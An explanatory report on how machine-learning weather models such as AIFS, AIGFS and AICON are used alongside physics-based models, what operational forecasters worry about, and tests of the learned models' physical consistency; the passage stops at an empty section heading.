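# Human oversight of machine-learning weather forecasts: what operational meteorologists worry about

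## How weather forecasts are made, and where learned models and forecasters come in

National weather services measure the present weather and compute how it will develop, and their meteorologists turn the result into forecasts and warnings for the public. For about seventy years, the services have computed the weather by solving physical equations. Since 2025, several have also run learned weather models, which predict the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in past weather data without solving those equations. Meteorologists now work with both kinds of model, and some have misgivings about the learned ones.

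### From observations to a warning

Suppose a winter storm is three days from a coastal city. The forecast begins with measurements from satellites, ground stations, ships, buoys, aircraft and weather balloons. These measurements have large gaps and contain errors, so the weather service first estimates the state of the whole atmosphere on a regular grid. Meteorologists call this estimate the analysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that supplies global forecasts to national services, makes its analysis by combining new observations with a short forecast from the previous run, according to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026).

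In the simplest case, the more precise source gets more weight. If the earlier forecast gives 10°C at one location with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 12°C with a typical error of 1 degree, the thermometer gets four times the weight and the best estimate is 11.6°C. ECMWF's method does this for the whole globe at once by searching for a starting state whose development over several hours fits the observations made throughout that time.

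A forecast model then computes the weather for the coming days from the analysis. Small errors in the analysis grow as the forecast advances, so services also run an ensemble of many forecasts from slightly different starting points or model versions. If 45 of 50 runs bring the storm ashore near the city, the forecaster has reason to be confident, but if the runs scatter along 500 kilometres of coast, the forecaster should tell people that the landfall location is still uncertain.

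Raw model output also has regular faults. A model with grid points tens of kilometres apart cannot represent a narrow valley, and may be too warm there on most clear nights. Services therefore compare past forecasts with past observations and fit a statistical correction. A basic version for temperature is

corrected value = a + b × forecast value,

with a and b fitted separately for each station. The UK's Met Office lists this stage, which it calls post-processing, among those that machine learning could improve.

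Everything so far is guidance, meaning model output that a forecaster weighs before issuing the official forecast. The service publishes the official forecast under its own name. For the storm, this might be a wind warning for the city from Thursday noon. The service also advises emergency managers, the officials who close roads and open shelters. Besides the warning, they often also need to know the earliest time the wind could arrive, the worst plausible case, and how sure the forecaster is.

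### Two ways to compute tomorrow's weather

A physics-based model holds the state of the atmosphere as a very long list of numbers, x: the pressure, wind, temperature and humidity at each grid point. The equations of motion, heat and moisture give the rate at which each number is changing, G(x). The program moves forward by a short time Δt and repeats. Schematically,

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt × G(x(t)).

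On a fine global grid, the time step Δt is measured in minutes. A ten-day forecast takes 2,880 five-minute steps. The model uses approximate formulas for turbulence, thunderclouds and other processes too small for the grid. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this type, ICON, which Germany's weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst, runs on a global mesh of triangles about 13 kilometres across.

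A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, F, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, θ. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and returns the state six hours ahead:

x(t + 6 h) = F(x(t − 6 h), x(t); θ).

The program feeds that answer back in as if it were the present and repeats, so forty steps produce a ten-day forecast. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens inside F. The first part condenses the global grid, whose points are roughly 30 kilometres apart, onto a coarser grid of 40,320 points. Sixteen layers then pass information between regions of the coarse grid, and the last part converts the result back into temperatures, winds and rainfall on the original grid.

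The values of θ come from training. ECMWF first trained AIFS on ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a consistent record of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. The training program took two successive states from 1979 to 2022, had the network predict the next one, measured the squared error, and adjusted θ slightly to reduce it. It did this 260,000 times. In a second phase, the program fed the network's predictions back in as input to forecast up to 72 hours ahead, and trained it against ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022. Both phases together took about three days on a supercomputer.

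Once the heavy computation of finding θ is done, each forecast takes little computing. Moldovan and colleagues report that a ten-day AIFS forecast takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor. The network takes forty long steps where ECMWF's physics-based model takes thousands of short ones, it works on a coarser grid, and its arithmetic suits graphics processors. The main US learned model needs about 0.3% as much computing to run as its physics-based counterpart. But Daryl Kleist, deputy director of the US government's Environmental Modeling Center, pointed out in a CBS News report, *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*, that such percentages leave out training.

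Learned models trained to minimise squared error smooth out detail, especially at longer range, and forecasters notice this on the charts. If a model predicts a sharp, intense storm 100 kilometres from where the storm turns up, squared error penalises it twice, once for the storm that did not come and once for the one it missed. A weaker, blurred storm scores better. The German developers tried training their own learned model, AICON, over eight successive three-hour steps, but found that this damped small-scale features and went back to single steps. In July 2026 the US National Weather Service instead lengthened its model's training forecasts to 72 hours and also changed the error measure. The service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) credits the changes together with less blurring. Two learned models can therefore show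 the same storm differently because their developers trained them differently, and a forecaster who does not know about those choices may think the difference has a meteorological cause.

F also contains no law of physics unless its developers add one. An earlier version of AIFS sometimes forecast negative rainfall, and in some places it forecast more rain from convection than in total. Moldovan and colleagues fixed both errors by adding a final layer that makes such values impossible, and the rainfall forecasts also improved. They did not try to enforce the conservation of mass or energy.

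### Why learned models still need physics-based ones

Most learned models depend on physics-based systems in two ways, the first of which is through their training data. No complete set of measurements covers the whole atmosphere every few hours from 1979 onwards, so a reanalysis uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns partly from real weather and partly from that model's estimates. AICON learned from a different reanalysis, ICON-DREAM, which the Deutscher Wetterdienst produced with ICON. Kleist told CBS News that much of the US models' gain in accuracy comes from training on analysis data of this kind. ECMWF is now producing ERA6, a successor to ERA5 that will cover more than 75 years. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) puts the first release towards the end of 2027.

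AIFS also depends on its starting point. Each forecast begins from the analysis of ECMWF's physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), so a change to the IFS can make AIFS forecasts worse even if AIFS itself hasn't changed. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that in tests before the IFS upgrade of May 2026, the first version of AIFS had errors in near-surface temperature up to 20% larger when it started from the new analysis. ECMWF retrained AIFS on samples of the new analysis, and the loss disappeared except for a small one in the Arctic, where the samples included little winter data. The developers found the problem because they were looking for it, but a forecaster would have seen only that a familiar model had become less reliable.

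McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, a model comparison supported by the World Meteorological Organization, also judge that current learned models cannot directly replace physics-based ones because they produce only some of the fields that services need. One answer is a hybrid that runs a physics-based model but continually adjusts its large-scale weather patterns towards those of a learned model. The local detail still comes from the physics-based model's equations.

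One exception to the double dependence is AI-DOP, an ECMWF prototype that both learns and forecasts from observations alone. It uses the latest 30 hours of measurements, in six-hour blocks, and can produce a forecast within minutes of the last ones arriving. By November 2026 ECMWF was running two versions every day, though with only part of the available observations. If the approach matures, it will greatly weaken the argument that learned models will always need physics-based ones.

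### What a forecaster does on a shift

Forecasters usually start a shift by getting a briefing from the outgoing forecaster and checking the current weather on satellite, radar and station reports. They then compare the latest model runs with these observations. If a run placed a storm 100 kilometres east of where the satellite now shows it, the run's forecast for later hours is less trustworthy.

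Forecasters then compare the models. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, who works at the US National Hurricane Center, explains that physics-based and learned models make different types of error, which helps forecasters see the full range of uncertainty. Agreement between two different methods is better evidence than agreement between two versions of the same method. But if both models start from the same analysis, an error in it can affect both forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. This is one reason forecasters keep going back to the observations.

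The forecaster then edits the forecast, for example by delaying the rain by three hours or strengthening the wind on an exposed headland. Warnings require a different kind of judgement because they depend on consequences as well as likelihood. A 30% chance of damaging gusts may justify a warning during the evening rush hour but not at four in the morning. Forecasters spend much of their remaining time explaining the risk to emergency managers, other officials and broadcasters, who will ask why the forecast has changed since yesterday.

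The role of learned models depends on the time scale of the forecast. Global learned models have grid points 13 to 30 kilometres apart and move in steps of three or six hours, which suits a storm three days away but is too coarse to follow a single thunderstorm. For a warning with half an hour's notice, forecasters rely on radar and detailed regional models, where physics-based modelling is still advancing. In the first week of November 2026, the US weather service introduced a new physics-based model for North America that updates every hour. The service's director, Ken Graham, said in CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026) that the added precision would help with forecasts, warnings and advice to local emergency managers.

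### Learned models in operation at the end of 2026

A model is operational when a service runs it on a fixed schedule, maintains it, and delivers its output to forecasters as a regular product. By early December 2026, ECMWF, the US National Weather Service and the Deutscher Wetterdienst were all running learned global models operationally. The starting dates below come from Moldovan and colleagues for the single AIFS forecast, ECMWF (2025) for the AIFS ensemble, ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) for the US models, and Göcke and colleagues for AICON.

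| Learned model | Service | What one run produces | Operational since |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single | ECMWF | One global forecast | 25 February 2025 |
| AIFS ENS | ECMWF | 51 global forecasts, 15 days ahead | 1 July 2025 |
| AIGFS | US National Weather Service | One global forecast, 16 days ahead | 17 December 2025 |
| AIGEFS | US National Weather Service | 31 global forecasts, 16 days ahead | 17 December 2025 |
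| HGEFS | US National Weather Service | 62 forecasts, half learned and half physics-based | 17 December 2025 |
| AICON | Deutscher Wetterdienst | One global forecast on a 13-kilometre mesh | 2 March 2026 |

On 12 May 2026, ECMWF moved both of its learned models to a second version and upgraded the physics-based IFS (ECMWF, 2026). It also stopped running learned models from outside developers in real time. A further version of AIFS, for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, was still experimental on 4 December, according to *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026). ECMWF sends its output to national services, whose forecasters use it as guidance, and issues no public warnings itself.

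The US service built its single-forecast model, AIGFS, by retraining Google DeepMind's learned model GraphCast, partly on the service's own analyses. The current version dates from the upgrade of 27 July 2026. The most interesting of the three US systems may be the hybrid ensemble, which pools 31 physics-based forecasts with 31 learned ones. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, found that the pool outperformed either half across all major atmospheric fields, though not for hurricane intensity. This fits Hogsett's remark about different types of error and gives a service a practical reason to keep both kinds of model.

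Germany's weather service ran AICON in technical operation from September 2025, and its forecasters assessed the model daily before it went into full use. The Met Office describes FastNet, its learned model with the Alan Turing Institute, as in development. The National Hurricane Center tried out a Google DeepMind hurricane model during the 2025 season and began using such models as guidance before the season ended. Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that by October 2026 hurricane forecasters were turning to AI more and more.

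So far, learned models have served as guidance for forecasters, who still produce the final forecast. Operational meteorologists worry that models which give answers without physical reasons will erode their own physical understanding, and that these models will fail in rare weather, when warnings matter most. They also fear that they will accept the output too readily and lose skills they no longer use. Some expect their employers to remove them from the process altogether, while others expect to stay and be held responsible for forecasts they had no way to check. One argument against these worries is that where a learned model is more accurate than the official forecast, a forecaster who overrides it may leave the public worse off.

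## What forecasters say they worry about

Most of the evidence on forecasters' worries comes from the United States, and much of it from one set of interviews. For *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) interviewed 29 forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023. They randomly picked local offices in parts of the country that get severe thunderstorms or coastal fog, then the rank of forecaster to invite from each. If an office had no time or no willing forecaster, they drew another office.

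Each forecaster reviewed a prototype that used machine learning to predict a single hazard, either severe hail, the type of thunderstorm to expect, or fog. These tools do much less than AIFS or GraphCast, which forecast the global atmosphere. Forecasters raised their worries when interviewers asked how they felt about the use of AI in forecasting. The interviewers did not go through a checklist, so a forecaster who did not mention a worry may still have had it. Wirz and colleagues list the worries without counting how many forecasters raised each one.

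### Open to AI, with reservations

None of the 29 forecasters interviewed opposed using AI in forecasting. Some strongly supported it, and the rest were open to it, with or without reservations. Reservations became more common in the later interviews, when forecasters had seen more of the technology, while the number of strong supporters stayed about the same.

The lack of opponents among the interviewees is limited evidence about forecasters as a whole. Wirz and colleagues point out that forecasters who disliked AI may have declined the invitation or kept quiet in front of the researchers. The interviewers belonged to an institute that develops AI tools for forecasters, which may have discouraged blunt answers. The sample is also small. If one forecaster in ten across the service opposed AI, a random sample of 29 would still include none of them about one time in 20 (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). The interviews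 make widespread opposition unlikely, but a sizeable minority could still oppose AI.

The researchers also tested whether the label "AI" puts forecasters off. They randomly assigned 17 forecasters to an interview that described the product as AI from the start, and 12 to one that called it "new guidance" until the end. When the interviewers then told the 12 that it was AI, none said this lowered their opinion of it. Several did not care, as long as the product verified well and helped them. A few became more interested, including one who had been neutral to slightly negative about machine learning.

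This was a weak test, because the description still named the technique and many of the later interviewees had already guessed. People may also hesitate to tell a researcher that a label has changed their mind. But a less direct comparison gave a similar result. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues analysed how the 16 severe-weather forecasters among the 29 judged the products. They found no meaningful difference between those who knew they were looking at AI and those who did not.

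Forecasters hoped AI would bring more accurate guidance, faster runs, finer detail, better correction of model errors, and help with finding patterns in more data than a person can read. Some of these hopes rested on misunderstandings. Several forecasters thought an AI product keeps learning from its mistakes after release, but developers usually train a model once and retrain it occasionally. One praised AI for being free of human bias, although people had labelled the training images for the thunderstorm product by hand. Such beliefs matter for oversight because a forecaster who thinks a model corrects itself has less reason to watch for recurring errors.

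### Worries about the quality of the forecast

Several of the 29 forecasters worried that AI would miss rare or extreme events because its training data contained so few of them. Some also worried that colleagues would rely on a product in conditions it had not been trained for. One forecaster, who had used machine learning in a master's degree, said that people come to trust a tool because it does well in ordinary weather, then use it in a situation outside its training data, where physical laws don't constrain it and "it could totally fall apart". For extremes, this forecaster would rather trust a physics-based model than a learned one trained on a single example from the county in question. This forecaster was among the best-informed people in the sample, so unfamiliarity with the technology does not explain the concern. Testing whether learned models do worse in extremes would require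 checking their forecasts against observations.

Cains and colleagues recorded how nine forecasters reacted on learning that the thunderstorm product had been trained on the output of one physics-based model and then applied to the output of another. Two trusted it less, three did not change their view, and four trusted it more, partly because they knew the second model well and the storms appeared where they expected them. Forecasters may share a general worry about using products outside their training data and still disagree about whether it is warranted for a particular product.

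Forecasters also disagreed about whether they need to know how a model works. One told Wirz and colleagues that forecasters find it hard to trust a "black box" even when its verification is good, and recalled that colleagues came to like the National Blend of Models, a statistical mix of many models' output, more once they could see what went into it. Another told Cains and colleagues that they would happily use a model that performed well without knowing how it worked. A third at first wanted to know how a model worked, but cared less once they trusted it somewhat.

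*An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* (Harrison, McGovern and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 133 people, including students, at the 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed, where forecasters and researchers try out new products together. Participants judged machine-learning products by much the same standards as any other guidance. The notable differences were between operational forecasters, researchers and academics, who disagreed about what makes a new product succeed in operations. Researchers have often attributed forecasters' hesitancy about machine learning to its opacity, and participants did want products whose behaviour somebody could explain, but forecasters seem to ask this of all guidance. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) reports that forecasters in South Korea who advised on a short-range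 rainfall model wanted to know the model's usual errors for each type of rain, the early signs of a growing storm, and how reliable a given prediction was locally.

The American forecasters also worried that AI guidance would change sharply from run to run. Suppose Monday's run has a storm hitting a city on Thursday, Tuesday's has it staying out at sea, and Wednesday's has it hitting the city again. The forecaster has to decide each time whether to change the official forecast, and explain any changes to emergency managers.

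A trial at the 2024 testbed gave this worry some support. Over five weeks, participants compared forecasts made seven days ahead by three early learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet v2) with those from the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US physics-based model. McGovern reports in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* that the learned models were less consistent from run to run and from day to day. Participants rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast best on four, but their average ratings did not differ significantly. The other two models did significantly worse.

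The comparison probably favoured the GFS slightly, because participants checked every forecast against the GFS's own analysis. They also preferred the GFS more often than the objective scores did, and McGovern suspects that they liked its more realistic detail. If so, the blurring that comes from training on squared error makes forecasters trust a learned model somewhat less, even where it does not make the forecast less accurate. Consistency between runs can also lead forecasters to trust a model too much, since it may give the same wrong answer four runs in a row.

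Some forecasters have objected that learned models lack physical consistency, meaning the output fields do not agree with one another or with physical laws. *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (Martin and Lin, 2026) describes an exchange at an AI workshop between operational forecasters and a researcher who worked on GraphCast. "I can't use this," the forecasters said. "There's no physical consistency." The researcher offered to optimise the model for the metrics they cared about if they named them.

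This reply answers only part of the objection. A model can have good average scores for both temperature and snowfall over many days and still forecast two feet of snow on the ground at 80°F (27°C) on one of them. Developers can rule out an impossible result once somebody has identified it, as ECMWF did with negative rainfall, but forecasters also have to worry about those that nobody has thought of yet. Inconsistent output also causes problems for models of air quality, river flow and ocean conditions, which take weather forecasts as input and often assume that the fields are consistent with each other.

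The workshop story is second-hand. It comes from the chief executive of a private weather company, one of 18 people whom Martin and Lin interviewed in 2025 and 2026. They chose people for their exposure to AI. Of the 18, eleven worked for companies, eight were AI practitioners, and only one, a meteorologist in charge at the National Weather Service, clearly came from a forecast office. The study is good evidence that the objection exists, but it doesn't show how many forecasters on shift would make it. ECMWF's developers have heard something similar from their users. Moldovan and colleagues write that strong overall scores are not enough to build trust, because forecasters also value physically plausible output and recognisable weather patterns.

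### Trust comes from use

Many of the 29 forecasters said that they could not judge AI guidance properly until they had used it. Cains and colleagues recorded early judgments of one new product. The 16 severe-weather forecasters rated it from 0 (no trust at all) to 10 (complete trust), first after a brief introduction and again after reading about its method, training, verification and developers. The first ratings ran from 2 to 8, and three forecasters refused to give one on so little information. The second ratings ran from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. Verification information raised trust most consistently, for 14 of the 16.

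No forecaster gave a rating of 10. One went from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the product before trusting it further. According to Cains and colleagues, forecasters usually then study a product's past successes and failures away from the forecast desk, and afterward watch it on shift alongside observations and other models. They do this with all new guidance, whether or not it uses AI, but have little time for it, especially during dangerous weather.

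This way of building trust works well for ordinary weather, because a forecaster can check a model's forecasts against the actual weather several times a week. It works less well for the events that worry forecasters most, such as record floods. A forecaster might watch a model for three years and come to trust it with good reason without ever seeing how it performs in one.

The American interviews ended in July 2023, before forecasters could get much experience with learned global models. ECMWF produced its first learned ensemble forecasts in June 2024, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026), and first ran a learned model operationally in 2025. Some of the worries from 2021 to 2023 were therefore expectations, which experience may since have eased or worsened.

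There is less evidence from outside the United States, but it is more recent, and some of it concerns models that forecasters were about to use. Before AICON's launch, German forecasters compared it with other models almost daily, mostly for Germany and its neighbours up to three days ahead. Göcke and colleagues report that the forecasters found its rainfall forecasts as good as those of the physics-based ICON. In a few extreme situations AICON predicted too little rain at the peak, but so did other models in the comparison. The developers took the forecasters' judgement as support for their decision to preserve small-scale detail in training. The account is short, gives no scores, and comes from the people who built the model. Still, the forecasters were able to test a machine-learning model before they depended on it, as the American forecasters had asked to do.

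Remes (2026) describes workshops that the Norwegian Meteorological Institute has held with its duty forecasters on how they interpret, trust and communicate both physics-based and machine-learning forecasts. The workshops fill a gap because weather services already produce a lot of verification, but mainly to monitor their models and write reports, while a forecaster on shift needs to know whether to believe that morning's run.

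### Worries about jobs

In the 29 interviews, many forecasters said they had feared that AI would replace them or remove them from the forecasting process. Others had heard this fear from colleagues but did not share it. One described people predicting that "everything's gonna be automated" but was less gloomy.

This worry covers both losing the job and keeping it but no longer forecasting. One forecaster told Wirz and colleagues that the work would be completely different within a decade or two. Forecasters would become "translators of science", spending less time on guidance and more with partners such as the Coast Guard. This forecaster and several others looked forward to the change. But a colleague who joined the service to predict the weather might see it as losing the work they came to do.

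Worries about jobs should be treated separately from worries about forecast quality, because better models affect them in opposite ways. If a new version of AIFS catches storms that the old one missed, forecasters have less reason to worry about the forecast but more reason to worry about their jobs. A weather service that responds to both worries with verification scores will reassure its staff about quality but alarm them about their jobs. Wirz and colleagues recommend that the National Weather Service tell forecasters clearly how new technology will and will not change their roles.

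Fear of losing their jobs probably does not explain why forecasters in the 2024 testbed preferred the physics-based GFS to the machine-learning models. According to McGovern, forecasters and non-forecasters alike rated the GFS best overall and GraphCast best among the learned models, and the non-forecasters had no forecasting jobs to protect. Self-interest may still influence what forecasters say about AI elsewhere. Forecasters said in interviews that their commitment to the best possible forecast outweighed any fear of replacement, but they were unlikely to tell an interviewer otherwise.

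In *Could AI cost me my job as a weather forecaster?*, the BBC weather presenter Derek Brockway puts that question to the Met Office. He quotes Aidan McGivern, a Met Office meteorologist, who thinks people want presenters they trust and who can explain the data. Brockway concludes that his job is safe for now, but his work is mostly communication, the part of the job that the American forecasters also expected to keep.

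### How common each worry is

No study here gives a percentage for any of these worries. The table uses the rough terms Wirz and colleagues used for their 29 interviews and adds findings from the other studies.

| Worry | Concerns | How widely forecasters voiced it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will miss rare or extreme events | Quality | Several of the 29 |
| People will use AI beyond its training data | Quality | Some of the 29; two of nine trusted a product less for this reason |
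| Forecasters cannot see how the output arises | Quality | Some of the 29; others cared more about performance |
| Forecasts will jump from run to run | Quality | At least one of the 29; the 2024 testbed found it in early learned models |
| Forecasters lack hands-on experience | Quality | Many of the 29 |
| Output is physically inconsistent | Quality | Forecasters at one workshop, by a second-hand account |
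| AI will replace or remove forecasters | Jobs | Many of the 29; others had only heard it from colleagues |

The list of concerns that Wirz and colleagues compiled includes neither loss of skill nor responsibility for forecasts that nobody can check. This is weak evidence that forecasters did not care about these issues, because the interviewers asked an open question and 17 of the 29 forecasters answered it before seeing the prototype. Skills also fade slowly, so forecasters who have encountered AI mainly in trials have had little chance to notice the loss.

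ACM, an association of certified meteorologists, has also addressed responsibility in a position statement that distinguishes expert meteorological opinion from AI output, mainly for court testimony and consulting. The statement allows expert witnesses to use machine learning as long as the final interpretation and conclusions are entirely their own.

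## Physical understanding: what it is, and whether checking a learned model requires it

When forecasters complain that nobody understands a learned model, they may mean any of three things. They may mean that people lack physical understanding, the ability to explain from atmospheric processes why a storm will deepen. They may mean that the forecast lacks physical consistency, because its fields disagree with one another or with physical laws. Or they may mean that people don't know how the model computes: what goes into it, how its developers trained it, and how its layers turn one state of the atmosphere into the next.

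Suppose a learned model forecasts a deepening storm over the Atlantic at 50°N, with pressure rising by 4 hectopascals (hPa) for every 100 kilometres from the centre. Above the friction near the surface, large-scale wind blows almost along the lines of equal pressure, because the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation nearly cancel. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. The balanced wind speed is

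V = (1 / ρf) × (pressure difference / distance),

where ρ is the density of the air and f is the effect of rotation, which grows with latitude. For this storm the formula gives about 30 metres per second, and the curve of the air around the centre lowers that to roughly 20. If the forecast shows winds of 10, its wind and pressure fields disagree and at least one of them is wrong. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, give a deep low without matching winds as their example of an inconsistent forecast.

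A forecaster who knows nothing about neural networks can notice the mismatch even when an engineer who knows every layer of the network misses it. According to Martin and Lin, many of the teams behind the first large learned models included no meteorologist. A trainee may have a perfectly consistent chart and still not know why the storm deepens.

A forecast can be physically consistent and still be wrong. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) describes a two-year run of Huawei's Pangu-Weather in which the air about 1.5 kilometres up averaged 8.4°C too cold by the second year. The pressure surfaces above had sunk by about as much as colder, denser air requires, so the temperature and pressure fields still agreed. No weather service would run the model for that long, but a five-day forecast can go wrong in the same way if it puts a storm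 in the wrong place but gives it winds that match its pressure.

### The argument that oversight weakens

The worry is easier to test as a chain of premises:

1. To oversee a forecast, a person must spot a mistake before the weather arrives.
2. Spotting it takes causal reasoning about the atmosphere.
3. Learned models remove cues that such reasoning uses.
4. So oversight weakens as services come to rely on learned models.

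The first premise holds for warnings. Learning on Friday that Thursday's wind forecast was too low doesn't help anyone who was on the road. But services also oversee models over months, by checking past forecasts, correcting regular errors and retraining versions that have got worse. ECMWF caught the temperature errors in AIFS this way before its 2026 upgrade, without needing a forecaster to spot them on a chart.

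The second premise is only partly true. A forecaster can see that a run already disagrees with satellite observations without needing any theory. A good verification record can also show when to be careful. The South Korean rainfall model in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* uses radar to predict rain up to six hours ahead. Its heavy-rain forecasts scored 0.60 at one hour and 0.13 at six, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Anyone can tell from these scores that the six-hour forecast of heavy rain deserves little weight.

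However, a model's record gives its average accuracy, and the forecaster has to judge a single case. If a model gets nine storms in ten right, the forecaster can't tell from that record whether it is wrong about tonight's storm.

*What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of realism, which helps to show what physics can add. A forecast has functional realism if it is close to what happened on the day. It has structural realism if, over many cases, forecasts have the same statistical character as real weather, such as the same average temperature and the same amount of variation. It has physical realism if it is compatible with scientific knowledge about the atmosphere. Ben-Bouallègue calls the check for physical realism falsification, a term from the philosophy of science. For example, a forecast of negative rainfall can be rejected without measuring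 the rain.

Storm Ciarán, which hit north-western Europe in November 2023, shows how the three can differ. Learned models predicted its track well but generally underestimated its strongest winds, and some poorly represented the processes that strengthened it.

Of the three, only physical realism gives a forecaster grounds to reject a particular forecast before the event. Functional realism depends on observations that do not exist yet, and structural realism describes a model's general behaviour. This is the best support for the second premise, but Ben-Bouallègue points out that a forecast can obey the laws of physics and still fail to match the weather. A forecaster can use those laws to reject impossible storms, but most wrong forecasts are of possible ones. To judge those, the forecaster has to reason about what is likely, for example that dry air entering a storm will weaken it, and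 such reasoning can also be wrong.

### What physical tests have found

The third premise depends on what learned models put on the chart. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested whether disturbances spread through Pangu-Weather as they do through the real atmosphere. They started from an average atmosphere for the season and, at every step, subtracted the change that the model would have made to it:

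x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

Here N is one step of Pangu-Weather, x̄ is the average atmosphere, and f is any steady push that the experimenters apply. The simulated atmosphere changes only in response to a disturbance they add. They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training ruled that out.

The disturbances spread at plausible speeds. In the experiment closest to the storm example, Hakim and Masanam lowered the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 kilometres up, by 100 metres in one region without adding a matching wind. After one hour, air was flowing in towards the low at about 5 metres per second. By three hours, it had reached about 10 metres per second and was turning to the right. After six hours, it was blowing almost along the height contours, close to geostrophic balance, which is roughly what theory predicts for that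 latitude.

The other three experiments also gave the results physics would suggest. Weak, steady heating in the tropics around Indonesia set off waves that reached the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. A disturbance on the Pacific jet stream produced lows and fronts in winter conditions, and much weaker lows in summer conditions. Tropical lows grew into hurricanes only if they began more than about 5 hPa deep. A strong tropical low died out when the experimenters removed its water vapour.

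Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments themselves and did not run a physics-based model for comparison, so the agreement is qualitative. But the tests started from the average atmosphere, which is smoother than any state in the training data, and a model that only matched past weather maps would be unlikely to pass all four.

Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, assessed the same model, Pangu-Weather, less favourably. Its grid points are about 28 kilometres apart, but its forecasts had too little energy in features smaller than about 500 to 700 kilometres. Five and a half days ahead, it forecast a central pressure of 986 hPa for Typhoon Doksuri. ECMWF's physics-based IFS forecast 957 hPa, and the typhoon actually reached 944 hPa.

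Bonavita also calculated how fast the air was rising and sinking in Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The model does not forecast this, but it can be worked out from the horizontal winds, because air that flows together near the surface has to rise. The vertical motion was about 40% weaker than in the physics-based model behind ERA5 and about half as strong as in the IFS. The averages cover only the oceans over a few days in September 2023, but the difference is large. Rising air produces cloud and rain, so a forecaster who looks at the vertical motion to see why the model forecasts rain in one place will find a weak, blurred signal. This is the clearest evidence for the third premise.

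Bonavita describes the wind and pressure fields as increasingly inconsistent, but the fault differs from the one in the storm example. Real winds depart slightly from geostrophic balance, and these departures make air rise in some places and sink in others. In Pangu-Weather, the departures were too small even relative to its weakened winds, and they shrank further as the forecast went on. A forecaster looking for winds that clash with the pressure field would instead find winds that match it too closely.

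These results are compatible with Hakim and Masanam's, because a disturbance can develop in the right way and still end up too weak and too smooth.

Some of the imbalance may come from the blurring. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, compared three learned models, GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, with ERA5. Most of the differences in balance disappeared after they smoothed ERA5 to each model's real level of detail. They looked only at single steps of 6 or 24 hours, whereas Bonavita followed forecasts for five days, so longer forecasts may have further problems. For the first day, though, it seems reasonable to read a learned model's chart like one from a coarser physics-based model.

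Kasteleyn and colleagues ran similar checks on ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020. The mismatch in the table is the typical difference between the forecast wind and the balanced wind, minus the same difference in ERA5. Zero is ideal, and a negative number means the forecast wind is closer to balance than the wind in ERA5. The last column gives the scale below which a forecast keeps less than half of ERA5's wind energy.

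| Model | Type | Mismatch at day 5 (m/s) | Mismatch at day 10 (m/s) | Finest scale kept at day 10 (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | Physics-based | 0.10 | 0.17 | 112 |
| NeuralGCM | Hybrid | −0.52 | −0.50 | 315 |
| Pangu-Weather | Learned | 1.74 | 1.76 | 505 |
| GraphCast | Learned | 0.40 | 2.08 | 1,127 |
| FuXi | Learned | 16.65 | 28.79 | 3,128 |

FuXi does have the fault in the storm example. By day five, the mismatch between its winds and pressures was almost 17 metres per second larger than in ERA5. Part of this may come from noise between neighbouring grid points, which Kasteleyn and colleagues suspect in FuXi's forecasts. The balance formula would magnify such noise because it uses differences between those points. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast stayed much closer to ERA5.

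Learned models therefore differ too much for a forecaster to apply a rule of thumb from one to another. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) found evidence of this by giving four learned models perfect values for one field, such as temperature, and checking the effect on other fields. Aurora and Prithvi WxC generally adjusted the other fields sensibly, but GraphCast sometimes made them worse.

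Other faults are too small to see on a chart. In Kasteleyn and colleagues' tests, GraphCast's atmosphere gained about 0.2% too much water a day. The IFS lost about 0.1% a day, so solving the equations does not guarantee a closed water budget either.

### Which faults newer models have reduced

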